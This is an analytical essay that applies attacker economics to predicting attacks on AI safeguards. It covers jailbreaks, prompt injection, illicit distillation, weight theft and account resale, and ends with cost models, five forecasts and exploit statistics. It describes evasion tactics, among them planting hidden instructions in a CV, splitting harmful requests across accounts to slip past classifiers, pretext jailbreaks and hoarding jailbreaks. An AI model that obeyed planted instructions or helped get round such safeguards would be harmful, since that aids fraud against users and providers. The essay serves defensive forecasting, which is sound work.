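# Using attacker economics to predict which AI safeguards will be attacked

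## The attacks, the attackers and the question

Attacker economics is the part of computer security that treats an attack as a decision. The attacker spends time and money, and risks some punishment, expecting to gain something worth more. Researchers developed the idea for ordinary internet crime, but it also offers a way to guess which safeguards around an AI model people will attack.

Most internet users leave several security gaps open and get through the year unharmed, even though security engineers usually assume that a system is only as strong as its weakest point. The idea of using attacker economics to predict attacks grew out of this puzzle, which *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft Research report, set out to explain. Similarly, *Myths and Misconceptions about Attackers and Attacks* (Groš, 2021) points out that professional intruders make little use of zero-day exploits,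 which attack software flaws that the maker does not know about and so has not patched. A zero-day is about as good a weapon as an intruder can have, but some cost several million dollars, and the buyer risks losing the whole purchase the first time a defender spots it. Phishing, which takes a plausible email and an inattentive reader, remains the most common way in.

By the engineers' standard, AI safeguards look weak. Developers still cannot fully prevent their models from helping with plainly criminal requests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the research, and new attacks keep succeeding against the newest models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Security Leaderboard* that the cost of breaking a leading model varied more than a hundredfold. As far as anyone has recorded, attackers use only a small part of what is in the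 research literature, and a fair amount of the trouble comes from ordinary methods such as stolen passwords. Breakability alone therefore doesn't explain which attacks they use. The question is whether attackers' costs and rewards explain this choice well enough to predict where the next attacks will fall.

### What stands around a deployed model

A safeguard is any measure that keeps people from misusing, hijacking or copying an AI system. Most of the strongest models run on servers their developers control, and customers send requests over the internet, so each request and its response pass through several safeguards.

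The first safeguards apply to the account. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer at the entrance to the service that checks who is calling, caps how much each caller may use in a given period (a rate limit) and bills for the use. Developers add their own checks. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, blocks fraudulent sign-ups, looks for unusual spikes in an account's activity, and warns or closes accounts that break its rules. These measures most hinder people who resell access or collect answers in bulk, because they need many accounts or a lot of traffic. They do much less to stop a single patient user with a valid credit card.

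Next, an input classifier, a smaller AI system, checks the request for signs of a forbidden purpose. The request then goes to the model, which its developer has trained to refuse certain requests, partly by showing it examples of refusals and partly by rewarding the answers that human or AI raters prefer. An output classifier then checks the answer. Developers rely on classifiers and refusal training to stop jailbreaks, and the two fail in different ways. Refusal training changes how a model behaves without removing the knowledge in it, so a reworded request can still get that knowledge out, as *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, acknowledges. An attacker who can retrain the model can sometimes undo the refusals with a few dozen examples. Classifiers that judge one exchange at a time tend to miss a harmful project that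 the user has split into innocent-looking pieces or spread over several accounts.

Classifiers also make a developer's product less useful to honest customers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), about a model released that June, explains that the classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, as a margin of safety. A developer can widen the margin to make attacks harder, but the classifiers will then refuse more requests from honest customers.

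An AI agent reads email, browses the web, runs code or spends money on its user's behalf, and the danger is that somebody else takes it over. Developers respond by limiting the agent's permissions. They can confine it to a sandbox, a closed-off environment with little outside access, or require a person's approval before it runs code. Unlike a classifier, these limits do not depend on recognising the attack. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C passes on the rule that an agent reading something from a stranger should have no more privileges than the stranger. An assistant that followed this rule could not send out company files while reading a stranger's email, whatever instructions the email contained.

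Every other safeguard depends on the security of the weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the model. Anyone who has the file can run the model without an account, classifier or rate limit, and can train away its refusals. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of AI companies' published policies, accordingly lists security for the weights separately from the measures that govern a model's use. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file for anyone to run, so no one needs to steal it, and users decide whether to keep the other safeguards.

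### The attacks

A jailbreak is an input or method that gets a model to do what its safeguards forbid. For instance, a user whose request for ransomware is refused might keep reframing it until the model writes the program. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which give access to probably harmless material inside the safety margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, so an attacker who finds one can keep using it without repeating the search.

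In direct prompt injection, a user types instructions that override the ones an application's developer gave the model. For example, a shopper might get a store's chatbot to reveal its confidential instructions. The category overlaps with jailbreaking, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies as one kind of direct prompting attack.

Indirect prompt injection requires no access to the AI system. The attacker plants instructions in content that the system will read, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against its user. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve the candidate for interview. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the content it reads as a single stream of text, with no enforced boundary between them, so David C doubts that anyone will ever fix the problem completely.

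Two other attacks target the model itself. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is an ordinary technique that becomes illicit when a firm obtains those outputs in violation of the provider's terms. For example, a rival might put millions of questions to a model through hundreds of accounts and train its own model on the answers. The copy is only approximate, but NIST notes that a different model can reach similar performance on the task, which may be all the copier wants. In weight theft, an intruder or an employee with the right access takes the actual model by copying the file of weights from the developer's servers.

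Access resale is the sale of a model's use through stolen, fraudulent or shared accounts. For example, a dealer might take over a company's account and rent it to strangers below the list price. The dealer does not have to trick the model. The dealer can also profit by substituting another model, because the buyer usually cannot verify which model is answering. Zhou and colleagues count this substitution among the typical aims of dishonest intermediaries. Resale also makes other attacks cheaper, because a jailbreaker who works from a rented account loses little when the provider closes it.

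### Who attacks, and for what

Zhou and colleagues sort adversaries by their access. Some can only send queries, some control web pages that the model will read, and some sit inside the supply chain. An engineer needs that classification to decide where to put a defence, but it is less useful to a forecaster. The job applicant with the doctored CV and a thief after credit card numbers have the same access, but a forecaster would expect them to behave very differently.

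Profit-seeking criminals want money from fraud, extortion or reselling access, and should lose interest when attacks stop being profitable. Rival developers want capabilities that they would otherwise need research and computing power to develop. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* interprets some of Anthropic's restrictions as a sign that the company is worried about such rivals, chiefly Chinese ones. States want intelligence, the means of sabotage, or parity with another state's technology. They can fund an operation for years without a financial return, and their operators don't risk arrest at home.

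Ideologues, including terrorist groups and some lone killers, want the harm itself or the attention it brings to a cause. Timm and colleagues cite lone actors who used models to plan shootings and bombings, and terrorist groups that used them in day-to-day operations. These cases do not by themselves show that anyone had to break a safeguard.

Hobbyists break models out of curiosity or for standing among their peers, and they like to publish, which makes attacks easier for everyone else. Timm and colleagues drew many of the techniques in their tests from forums, chat servers and public code, where hobbyists and researchers trade them. A criminal can collect the same techniques for free. Providers patch the exact wording of widely shared jailbreaks, so the criminal has to adapt the underlying trick, but this still takes less work than inventing a new one.

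The last group, website owners who resent scrapers (programs that collect pages in bulk, in this case to feed AI systems), are unusual attackers. An owner who plants hidden instructions for scrapers gets some relief from unwanted traffic, or just the satisfaction of spoiling the collected data, and only has to add a line of text to a page they already control.

Groš complains that security researchers routinely fail to distinguish between kinds of attacker, and argues that the difference affects whether earlier victims can warn a target. Criminals use the same methods on many targets, so an early victim can warn the others. When a well-funded group targets a single organisation, there is no earlier victim to warn it.

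### When an attack is worth making

The criminals who prey on ordinary internet users have limited gains and real costs, and they have to come out ahead on average. *Security, Cybercrime and Scale*, another Microsoft Research paper, builds its account of such crime on these constraints. An attack is worth making when the chance of success times the gain exceeds the cost of developing it, the cost of carrying it out and the expected punishment. In symbols:

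p × G > D + E + q × L

Here p is the chance that the attack works, and G is what the attacker gets if it does. D is the cost of development, and E is the cost of execution. q is the chance of punishment, and L is the loss from punishment, which may be a prison term for a fraudster and a closed account for a hobbyist. All of these are the attacker's own estimates, which can be wrong.

Different safeguards affect different terms. A good classifier lowers p and raises D. Account checks raise E and, to some extent, q. Limits on an agent's permissions mostly reduce G, because an attacker who hijacks the agent finds little worth taking.

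Development is a fixed cost: the attacker pays it once, however many victims follow. Execution and expected punishment recur with each further victim or use, and together they make up the marginal cost, m. If g is the gain from one successful use, then n uses are worthwhile when

n × (p × g − m) > D

In an invented example, a fraudster spends $2,000 developing a jailbreak. Each use costs $1 in fees and risk, and three uses in ten succeed, bringing in $10 each. The average use therefore earns $3, or $2 after costs, and the fraudster breaks even after 1,000 uses. If the provider notices the jailbreak and blocks it after 400 uses, the fraudster loses $1,200. If the provider never finds the jailbreak but tightens its account checks until each use costs $4, the fraudster loses an average of $1 per use, so more uses only increase the loss.

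In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research calls an attack scalable when its cost hardly depends on the number of people attacked, and non-scalable when each victim takes separate effort. Herley said in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* that with a scalable attack, "you attack everyone as often as possible."

AI developers have begun to grade jailbreaks along similar lines, though for another purpose. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale with four criteria. Capability gain, meaning how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available, corresponds roughly to G. Breadth is the number of distinct tasks on which the technique works, and so bears on n. Ease of weaponization is close to E, and discoverability to D. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak that led a model to the Log4Shell software flaw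 when it became public in December 2021 would have been serious. The same jailbreak scores zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. G therefore has to be measured against the attacker's next-best option, and it can fall sharply without any change to the model or its safeguards. The scale measures how much damage a jailbreak could do, but it has no term for punishment and does not predict how many people will attempt the jailbreak.

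### What would count as a successful prediction

A forecast should specify which safeguards people will attack, what kind of attacker will do it and roughly how often, so that it could turn out to be false. An example is "Over the next year this provider will close more accounts for resale than for the use of universal jailbreaks, and most of the resellers will be criminals out for money." "Jailbreaks will remain a problem" specifies none of these things.

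The inequality can be made to fit any outcome if gains and costs are inferred from whether an attack happened. For example, one can conclude that a safeguard nobody attacked must have been too expensive to attack. A forecaster therefore has to estimate gains and costs from something other than the record of attacks, such as the going price of a stolen account or the hours that hired testers need to break a model. This is harder for attackers who do not want money, because one can always assume they got enough personal satisfaction to justify whatever they spent.

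An economic forecast should also beat simpler ones. "Attackers will do next year what they did last year" is probably a strong competitor, and "attackers will go for the weakest safeguard" is the engineers' rule. When the weakest safeguard also protects the most valuable target, the economic forecast and the engineers' rule make the same prediction, so a success doesn't favor either. The cases that help compare them are weak safeguards that protect little of value and strong ones that protect something valuable. Even then, the forecaster has to specify whose count of attacks will be used to judge the forecast, since a provider can count the accounts it closed but not the ones it missed.

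The best test probably comes when a provider raises one of the attackers' costs on a known date, for example by demanding identity documents from new customers. Some attackers will pay more, some will give up, and others will turn to substitution, which means switching to another route, model or crime. Timm and colleagues warn that people stopped by one model's safeguards may look for another model. A forecaster who understood the attackers' costs should be able to predict, before the date, roughly how many will respond in each way.

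## When an attack that works still does not pay

An attack can succeed on thousands of people and still lose money, because the attacker also pays for the attempts that fail. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley use this as their main explanation for why so many careless internet users come to no harm. Later models, including two about AI, build on the same calculation.

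### How a crowd protects its careless members

The rule that a system is only as strong as its weakest point assumes an attacker who studies one target until they find a way in. Florêncio and Herley point out that two billion internet users cannot each have such an attacker, because there are far fewer attackers than users. They therefore model a population of attackers facing a population of users. Each attacker tries a method on as many strangers as possible, wants only money, and cannot tell in advance who is careless or who has anything worth taking.

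The expected profit from a method is then

profit = (1 − s) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + p_N G_N) − C(N)

N is the number of people attacked, and C(N) is the cost of reaching them all. For each person, p is the chance that the method works and G is what the attacker would gain. s is the chance that somebody else, such as the victim's bank, stops the fraud. Each person can lower their own p by taking more care, so the attacker's income depends on the combined care of everyone attacked. Economists call this a sum-of-efforts defence. If enough people take care, the method loses money and attackers drop it, which protects careless people too.

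The paper's recurring example is the password made from a pet's name. About a fifth of users choose a pet's name or a significant date, yet by the estimates Florêncio and Herley cite, fewer than one user in twenty has an account hijacked in a year. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose an attacker spends $1 on each of a million bank customers to find out a pet's name. One customer in ten uses the name as a password, so the attacker gets into 100,000 accounts. The banks block or reverse 95 percent of the thefts, and the other 5,000 bring in $100 each. The attacker loses $500,000 overall, because each name costs $1 to find and brings in 50 cents on average.

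If half of the people with pet-name passwords changed them, a pet's name would be worth only 25 cents to an attacker, and the other half would be safer without doing anything. Florêncio and Herley conclude that how common a bad habit is matters at least as much as how bad it is.

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) explains that a thief with a stolen bank password still has to move the money somewhere the bank cannot recall it. This usually takes a money mule, a person who accepts the transfer and sends the money on by an irreversible route. A mule can handle only one or two transfers before the bank starts reversing them, so the supply of mules limits the business more than the supply of passwords does.

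Florêncio and Herley's model excludes attackers who know their victims, want revenge or fame, or have settled on a single target. Weight theft therefore falls outside it, because one company holds the file and an intruder can study that company for months, so the weakest-link rule applies again. Jailbreaking a leading AI model is closer to weight theft than to password guessing, since every jailbreaker faces the same few safeguards and can copy whatever works. Indirect prompt injection fits Florêncio and Herley's model best. Someone who plants instructions on a public web page can't choose which agents read it, and many of those agents will filter out the text or have nothing worth stealing. Each user who restricts an agent's permissions makes the planted page slightly less profitable, which also helps users who haven't restricted theirs.

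### What the wrong victims cost

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, starts from an online catalogue of scam emails. In 51 percent of them the supposed fortune was in Nigeria, and in another 34 percent it was elsewhere in West Africa. Most readers recognise the story at once, and because it is invented, the scammer could just as easily set it in Switzerland.

Herley argues that scammers can send the emails for almost nothing, but answering the replies takes a lot of work. Each reply begins a long correspondence, which the scammer conducts by hand and which earns nothing if the other person backs out. An absurd story puts sceptics off before they waste the scammer's time, so the people who still reply are the ones most likely to pay.

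To put this in a formula, let d be the density of viable victims, meaning the share of the population from whom the attacker would actually get money. G is the net gain from a viable victim, and C is the cost of pursuing someone who yields nothing. Pursuing everyone pays when d × G is greater than (1 − d) × C, which rearranges to

d > C / (G + C)

If one person in a hundred is viable, a successful attack has to bring in more than 99 times what a failed one costs. Spam easily meets this condition because a failed attempt costs almost nothing. Most attacks that need a person's attention do not meet it, so the attacker has to select targets.

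Selection brings errors of its own. If the attacker pursues a share t of the viable people and a share f of the others, the expected return from a population of N is

N × (d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C)

A more selective attacker wastes less effort because f falls, but t also falls because some viable victims look like unviable ones. Herley considers a case where a success gains nine times what a failure costs, and where the attacker, given one viable and one unviable person, ranks the viable one higher 90 percent of the time. If one person in ten is viable, the attacker profits most by pursuing 82 percent of the viable people. If one in a hundred is viable, that share falls to 34 percent. This tenfold drop in density cuts the number of victims almost 24-fold and, by the formula, the attacker's profit about thirtyfold.

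Attackers learn what a good victim looks like by finding some, so they struggle to get better at selection when victims are rare, and they may run out of money first. In another of Herley's examples, each attempt costs $20 and one in a thousand succeeds. An attacker who starts with $10,000 has a 60 percent chance of spending it all before the first success, however large the prize.

Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley counted the emails scammers send but had no data on which ones work. Newcomers with little money might copy the Nigerian format because it is cheap and familiar, while a smaller number of better-disguised scams earn more. Herley's formula would still hold, because it doesn't depend on why scammers mention Nigeria. But the emails would be weaker evidence that attackers choose the most profitable strategy, and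 forecasts based on attacker economics assume that attackers at least roughly do so.

Attacks on AI systems that look alike technically can need very different densities of worthwhile targets to be profitable. Hidden text on a web page costs its author the same whether ten agents read it or ten million, so it can be profitable at a very low density if the payoff, such as a favourable product recommendation, needs no follow-up. An attacker who has to explore each hijacked agent by hand needs a much higher density of agents with access to something valuable. Stolen AI accounts are easier to sort through, because a dealer can test each one with a single request and loses almost nothing by discarding those that fail.

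Herley also found that variety protects people. When one person in a hundred is viable, dividing the same potential victims into 20 groups that each need their own attack reduces the number of victims by a factor of 17. Agents that run on the same few models lose some of this protection, to the extent that one planted text works on all of them.

### When a language model does the attacker's work

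Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, asked what happens to these calculations when the attacker's labour becomes cheap. Their model has three terms:

value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the attack

The last term is a fixed cost, and it pushes criminals towards popular software. An attack on a program with 10,000 users costs less to develop than one on a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. The need for scale also keeps attacks crude. Ransomware locks victims' files because nearly everybody wants their files back. A particular victim might pay far more to keep a secret, but finding it would take a person many hours of reading.

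A language model could change both calculations. If it finds flaws cheaply, the fixed cost falls and programs with few users become worth attacking. If it can read a victim's files, the profit per victim rises. The model's mistakes matter less to a criminal than to an honest business, because a criminal whose attempts fail one time in ten loses only about a tenth of the value.

Carlini and colleagues tested both possibilities with models available in early 2025. For the first, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet examine 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It reported flaws in 54 of them, and the researchers confirmed 19 by hand, three of them severe. The computing cost $270, or $90 for each severe flaw. They judged this too expensive for a criminal, noting that companies with millions of users pay an average bounty of only $501 for the same kind of flaw. Only one developer replied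 when the researchers reported the flaws, so an attacker who did search might have plenty of time to exploit them.

For the second, they used half a million emails from the energy company Enron. A conventional scanning tool found just over 300 passwords for $1.50, and about 30% of its reports were false alarms. A language model found over 600 for $60 to $100, with a false alarm rate below 5%. The researchers estimated that the extra cost was justified if a password was worth more than 40 cents. A stronger model, given everything each employee had sent and received, correctly identified one who was having an affair with a colleague. Running that model over the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars, a high cost for finding one person to blackmail.

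One of the experiments also required a jailbreak. To get a model to look for social security numbers in about 84,000 scanned pages of government files, the researchers had to give it an innocent-sounding reason. It still refused 1,067 of the images, but that was such a small part of the total that they didn't try anything more sophisticated. A thief with the same files would probably have made the same choice, since a better jailbreak could have added little more than one percent to the haul.

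Carlini and colleagues expected the attacks to become profitable as prices fell, and prices have fallen quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games has dropped about 13-fold a year. The cost drops fastest when a level of performance is new, by 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. The $270 search of May 2025 would cost about $6 by November 2026 if prices fell 13-fold a year, or about $26 if they fell 4.7-fold.

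Such estimates depend heavily on which test is used. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only about threefold on another. None of these tests measures the search for software flaws, so the projected prices are rough. The criminal's other expenses may hardly fall. Someone still had to check 54 reports by hand in the 2025 experiment, and a cheaper model does not lower a money mule's fee.

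In the invented attack on pet-name passwords, the attacker who lost $500,000 would make $400,000 if a model could find each name in public posts for 10 cents. The profit may not last, because other attackers can buy the same model. Florêncio and Herley describe thieves who break into an account only to find that several others have already emptied it. Still, a drop in one price can make a weakness dangerous after years when it was safe to leave alone, even if the weakness itself has not changed.

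A criminal who can sort stolen emails with an open-weight model has no safeguard to defeat, so cheap AI does not necessarily lead to more jailbreaks. Jailbreaks for the leading models should be most valuable for tasks that weaker models cannot do, and those tasks change with every release.

### Saving a jailbreak for a better model

A jailbreak that still works next year might unlock a much more capable model than it does today. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay from July 2026, uses this idea to build a simple decision model of when to use a jailbreak.

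The attacker has one strong jailbreak and can wait Δ months before using it. Waiting is risky, because the provider may improve its classifiers, somebody else may find and report the same trick, or the trick may fail on the next model. The essay assumes that the chance of the jailbreak still working halves every h months. Meanwhile the models improve, with capability doubling every τ months, and each doubling adds one more unit of value. A jailbreak worth $100 today would be worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting is the chance that the jailbreak survives times what it is then worth:

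U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay:

Δ* = h / ln 2 − τ, or zero if this is negative

The term h / ln 2 is the jailbreak's average remaining life, about 1.44 times its half-life. The essay uses 4.3 months for τ, based on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI models can complete. If the half-life is 12 months, the average life is 17.3 months and the best delay is about 13 months. By then the jailbreak has a 47 percent chance of still working, but a working one is worth four times as much, so the attacker expects 1.9 times the value of using it immediately. If the half-life is below about three months, the attacker does best to use the jailbreak immediately.

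The 13-month delay assumes the attacker uses the jailbreak only once. Suppose instead that the attacker can keep using it until it fails, earning more each month as the models improve. The best delay is then the average life of an unused jailbreak, minus τ, minus the average life of one in use. If use shortens the half-life from 12 months to one, the attacker should still wait 11 to 12 months. If use shortens it to six months, the best delay is a little over four months. At nine months or more, the attacker should start at once. Saving a jailbreak therefore makes sense mainly when using it would quickly expose it, as a campaign across thousands of accounts might. An attacker who asks a few careful questions a week has less reason to wait.

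The essay also treats a dollar next year as equal to a dollar today. An attacker who values money 5 percent less for each month of delay should wait about five months in the original example, and one who values it 16 percent less should not wait at all. Criminals who live on what they steal or expect to be arrested probably value delayed money much less, while an intelligence service can be patient.

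The assumption of linear growth is the least secure, and the essay acknowledges that it could be wrong in either direction. If the value of misuse doubled whenever capability did, an attacker whose jailbreak had a half-life longer than 4.3 months would always do better by waiting another month, and so would never use it. If value levels off, as it may once a model writes phishing emails that fool most readers, the attacker gains nothing by waiting. Free models also improve, so a jailbreak's advantage over the next-best option need not grow at the same rate as capability.

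According to the essay, it is reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, as others stockpile secret software exploits, so current safeguards may look stronger than they are. The essay gives no recorded case. We would see few strong attacks whether attackers were saving them or didn't have them. But of these two explanations, only hoarding should lead to a burst of new and unusually strong jailbreaks soon after a large jump in what models can do.

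### What attackers do when one route gets dearer

Florêncio and Herley's attacker compares the available methods and uses the one that pays best. When a method stops paying, the attacker switches to another, which limits what a defender gains by making any single attack more expensive.

A hypothetical fraudster needs thousands of persuasive messages and makes a monthly profit of $5,000 with a jailbroken leading model, $4,600 with an open-weight model, or $3,000 writing by hand. The leading model's provider then improves its safeguards, which adds $2,000 a month to the cost of jailbreaking. The fraudster switches to the open-weight model and loses only $400 a month. The provider can truthfully report fewer jailbreaks, but the people receiving the messages will hardly notice a difference. Without a suitable open-weight model, the same safeguards would have cost the fraudster the full $2,000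 a month.

An attacker can switch to the next best route, so a safeguard can raise the attacker's costs by no more than the difference between the two. That difference is small for routine fraud, because many tools can do the job. It should be much larger for a task that only one or two models can perform, and some attackers may then give up if the safeguard is expensive to bypass. Forecasting the effect of a new safeguard requires estimating what the alternatives would cost, including those that don't involve AI.

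Ransbotham and Mitra describe a similar problem in ordinary software security. When researchers disclose a flaw immediately, security firms become more vigilant and attackers exploit the flaw less. But Ransbotham and Mitra think it possible, perhaps likely, that attackers then concentrate on organisations that no such firm protects. They add that a similar argument applies to flaws not disclosed immediately. They did not measure this diversion.

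Attackers do not all switch to the same new route, because each route has its own fixed cost and attackers have different skills. Florêncio and Herley use these differences in cost to explain why several ways of stealing the same passwords coexist. A dealer in stolen accounts who loses access to one AI provider can sell accounts from another with almost no retraining. The next move of a rival developer cut off from one provider's answers is harder to forecast, because it could collect another provider's answers, do more of its own research or try to steal the weights, and these options differ enormously in cost and risk.

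### Five predictions

The models support the following predictions about AI safeguards. Each one includes a result that would count against it.

1. People who want to profit from access to AI models will mostly steal, fake or share accounts, using passwords and payment fraud that worked before language models existed. When a provider closes this route, they will move to another provider's accounts sooner than develop new attacks on the model. The prediction fails if incident records show that resellers depend mainly on jailbreaks or other attacks specific to AI.

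2. Criminals who jailbreak models will use public tricks, simple pretexts and small adaptations of both, and will turn to open-weight models where these are good enough. Expensive universal jailbreaks will come mainly from researchers, hobbyists and well-funded groups. Repeated cases of ordinary fraudsters paying for new universal jailbreaks, to do work that a free model could have done, would refute this. If hoarding is common, the strongest new jailbreaks will also cluster in the months after a major release.

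3. Most prompt injection on the open web will be crude text aimed at any system that reads it, with payoffs that need no follow-up. Attackers will reserve tailored injections for agents that can spend money or reach valuable secrets. If they tailor them just as often for agents with little access, the density model is wrong about this kind of attack, unless AI has made tailoring almost free.

4. Illicit distillation will concentrate on the newest and most capable models, because a developer can copy an older one's abilities from cheaper sources. Rival developers will do most of it, through large numbers of accounts, and will replace accounts that the provider closes, since the research they avoid is worth far more than the accounts. It would count against this prediction if the copying stopped after modest increases in cost, or if most of it targeted models that open-weight alternatives already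 match.

5. Theft of a leading model's weights will remain much rarer than any of the other four, and states or insiders will account for most attempts. Ordinary criminals can rent access or download an open-weight model, and would struggle to sell a file that few buyers have the hardware to run. Several thefts by criminal groups with no state behind them would show that this reasoning has missed a source of profit.

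## What records of ordinary computer crime show

Security firms have logged attacks on ordinary computers for decades, and a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, lists most of the software flaws that attackers could have used. Comparing the two shows whether attackers choose flaws as the economic models predict. The catalogue gives every published flaw a number, and its new entries for 2026 passed 100,000 by November (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026). To use a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Writing that code and making it work reliably on strangers' machines is a fixed cost.

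### Why attackers keep their old exploits

*The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) assumes that a new exploit is expensive and that an existing one costs almost nothing to keep running. An attacker therefore puts off adopting a new exploit for as long as the old one brings in enough. Most advice on patching assumes instead that attackers will sooner or later use any serious flaw they can. The model covers mass attackers, who go after internet users in general and mostly take their exploits from a shared pool.

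In the model, an exploit works at first on a share θ of N machines. Owners patch their machines at a rate λ, so after time t the number still exposed is

N × θ × e^(−λt)

A new exploit costs C to develop, and each compromised machine brings in r. The attacker's discount rate, δ, measures how much less they value money that arrives later. M is the number of machines that the new exploit would reach and the old one never could. The best time to introduce the new exploit is then

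T* = (1/δ) × ln(C/r − M × δ/(λ + δ))

as long as the quantity in brackets is at least 1. C/r is the number of compromised machines needed to pay for the exploit. The attacker waits longer when development is expensive, and less long when each machine earns more or when the new exploit opens up many new machines. A second flaw in the same version of the same program opens up hardly any, because the machines that have one flaw also have the other.

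Suppose an old exploit works on 50,000 machines, each earning the attacker 10 cents a month. The software maker releases a new version with a different flaw, and an exploit for it would cost $3,000. While only 2,000 people have upgraded, the new exploit would add $200 a month and take 15 months to pay for itself. Once 30,000 have upgraded, it would add $3,000 a month and pay for itself in one month. The attacker is better off waiting, even though the new version was vulnerable from the day it came out.

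Allodi and colleagues predict from the model that mass attackers will exploit only one flaw per software version, mostly choose flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to take up new ones. With ordinary discount rates, they should take more than 100 days to do so.

The test used records from Symantec, whose security products had logged up to three years of attacks on more than a million computers. Allodi and colleagues paired successive attacks on similar machines and measured the time between them. (The "two million attack signatures" in the paper's subtitle are 2,324,500 rows of paired attacks, which involve 1,573 distinct signatures.) If attackers are work-averse, the second attack should usually exploit the same flaw as the first, less often a new flaw in a different version of the program, and almost never a new flaw in the same version.

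Repeat attacks on the same flaw were the most common kind in all four types of software. The rest of the predicted order held for plug-ins, but the difference was too small to establish an order for server software, and office software had no attacks of either rarer kind. The order was reversed in Internet Explorer because of a single pair of flaws in version 7. The exploit for one was essentially the exploit for the other with the code rearranged and the variables renamed, so the second cost almost nothing to make. The model allows a second exploit when C is close to zero, but Allodi and colleagues arrived at this explanation after seeing the exception.

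The delays were much longer than 100 days. It took about 800 days for a machine to become more likely to face an attack on a new flaw than on the old one. About 20 percent of attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit.

The evidence for the second prediction is less direct. In the regressions, easily exploited flaws were associated with fewer attacked machines. This fits the model, in which a cheap exploit needs fewer victims to break even, whereas a simple preference for easy flaws might have led to more attacked machines. Once the regressions controlled for the type of user, every coefficient had the predicted sign, but the model accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in the number of machines attacked.

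Allodi and colleagues also consider other explanations. Only a handful of people may be able to write good exploits, and they may be too busy to write more, rather than reluctant to. The competition among many sellers in the underground markets is evidence against this. Attackers may also struggle to find suppliers for the other parts of an attack. The Symantec data can't show which explanation is right, because they don't identify who wrote or used an exploit.

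Owners of ordinary software patch their machines one at a time, and it can take more than six months for 90 percent of vulnerable machines to get a fix. The provider of a hosted AI model can change the safeguards for every user on the same day, so a public jailbreak is unlikely to keep working for 1,000 days. Allodi and colleagues also assume that attackers can disguise an old exploit with little effort to get past detection, and say they would have to revise their model if defenders could recognise every variant of an attack. A work-averse jailbreaker can therefore be expected to look for a new trick only when the provider has learned to block every rewording of the old one.

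### A few flaws draw most of the attacks

The same Symantec records show that attackers spread their efforts unevenly. Allodi's *The Heavy Tails of Vulnerability Exploitation* reports 75.7 million attacks on 374 flaws between July 2009 and December 2012.

| Software | Exploited flaws | Attacks (millions) | Share of attacks on the top 5% of flaws | Share on the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 87 | 47.3 | 91.3% | 96.5% |
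| Office and email programs | 146 | 3.2 | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| Browsers | 55 | 0.6 | 68.2% | 91.3% |
| Plug-ins | 86 | 24.8 | 24% | 31% |

About four flaws, five percent of the Windows flaws, drew some 43 million attacks. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, and its average describes hardly any of its members. Allodi tested whether the attacks follow a power law, the best-known heavy-tailed distribution. It clearly did not fit the attacks on plug-ins, and Allodi could neither confirm it nor rule it out for the other categories.

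Plug-ins such as Flash and Java are a large exception, accounting for a third of all attacks. Allodi suggests that people seldom update software that runs in the background. If so, many old exploits would have stayed profitable at the same time, and old Java flaws did continue to attract many attacks. For Apple's QuickTime player, however, a second exploit became popular only after use of the first had fallen sharply, as expected if attackers replace an exploit when it becomes less effective.

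More recent data also show that few exploited flaws are widespread. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that half of all exploited flaws turned up at no more than 0.02 percent of organisations, and fewer than 5 percent turned up at more than one organisation in ten.

All these figures leave out the flaws that nobody exploited, which are the great majority. About 2.5 percent of published flaws are ever exploited, according to Empirical Security's *Latest version of the industry's leading exploitation prediction model* (2026), while Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* gives around 5 percent. CyberScoop reported that in 2025 attackers exploited 422 of the more than 40,000 flaws published that year, or about 1 percent. The 2025 figure will grow, because attackers often start exploiting a flaw long after its publication.

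### Forecasting which flaws come next

Security teams cannot patch everything at once, so they need to guess which few flaws attackers will use. The usual guide was a severity score, which rates how much damage a flaw could do. Cisco Talos' *Less panic patching more precision* describes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which instead estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. EPSS is a statistical model based on features associated with past exploitation. One of the most useful features is whether someone has published exploit code, which saves the next attacker much of the development work.

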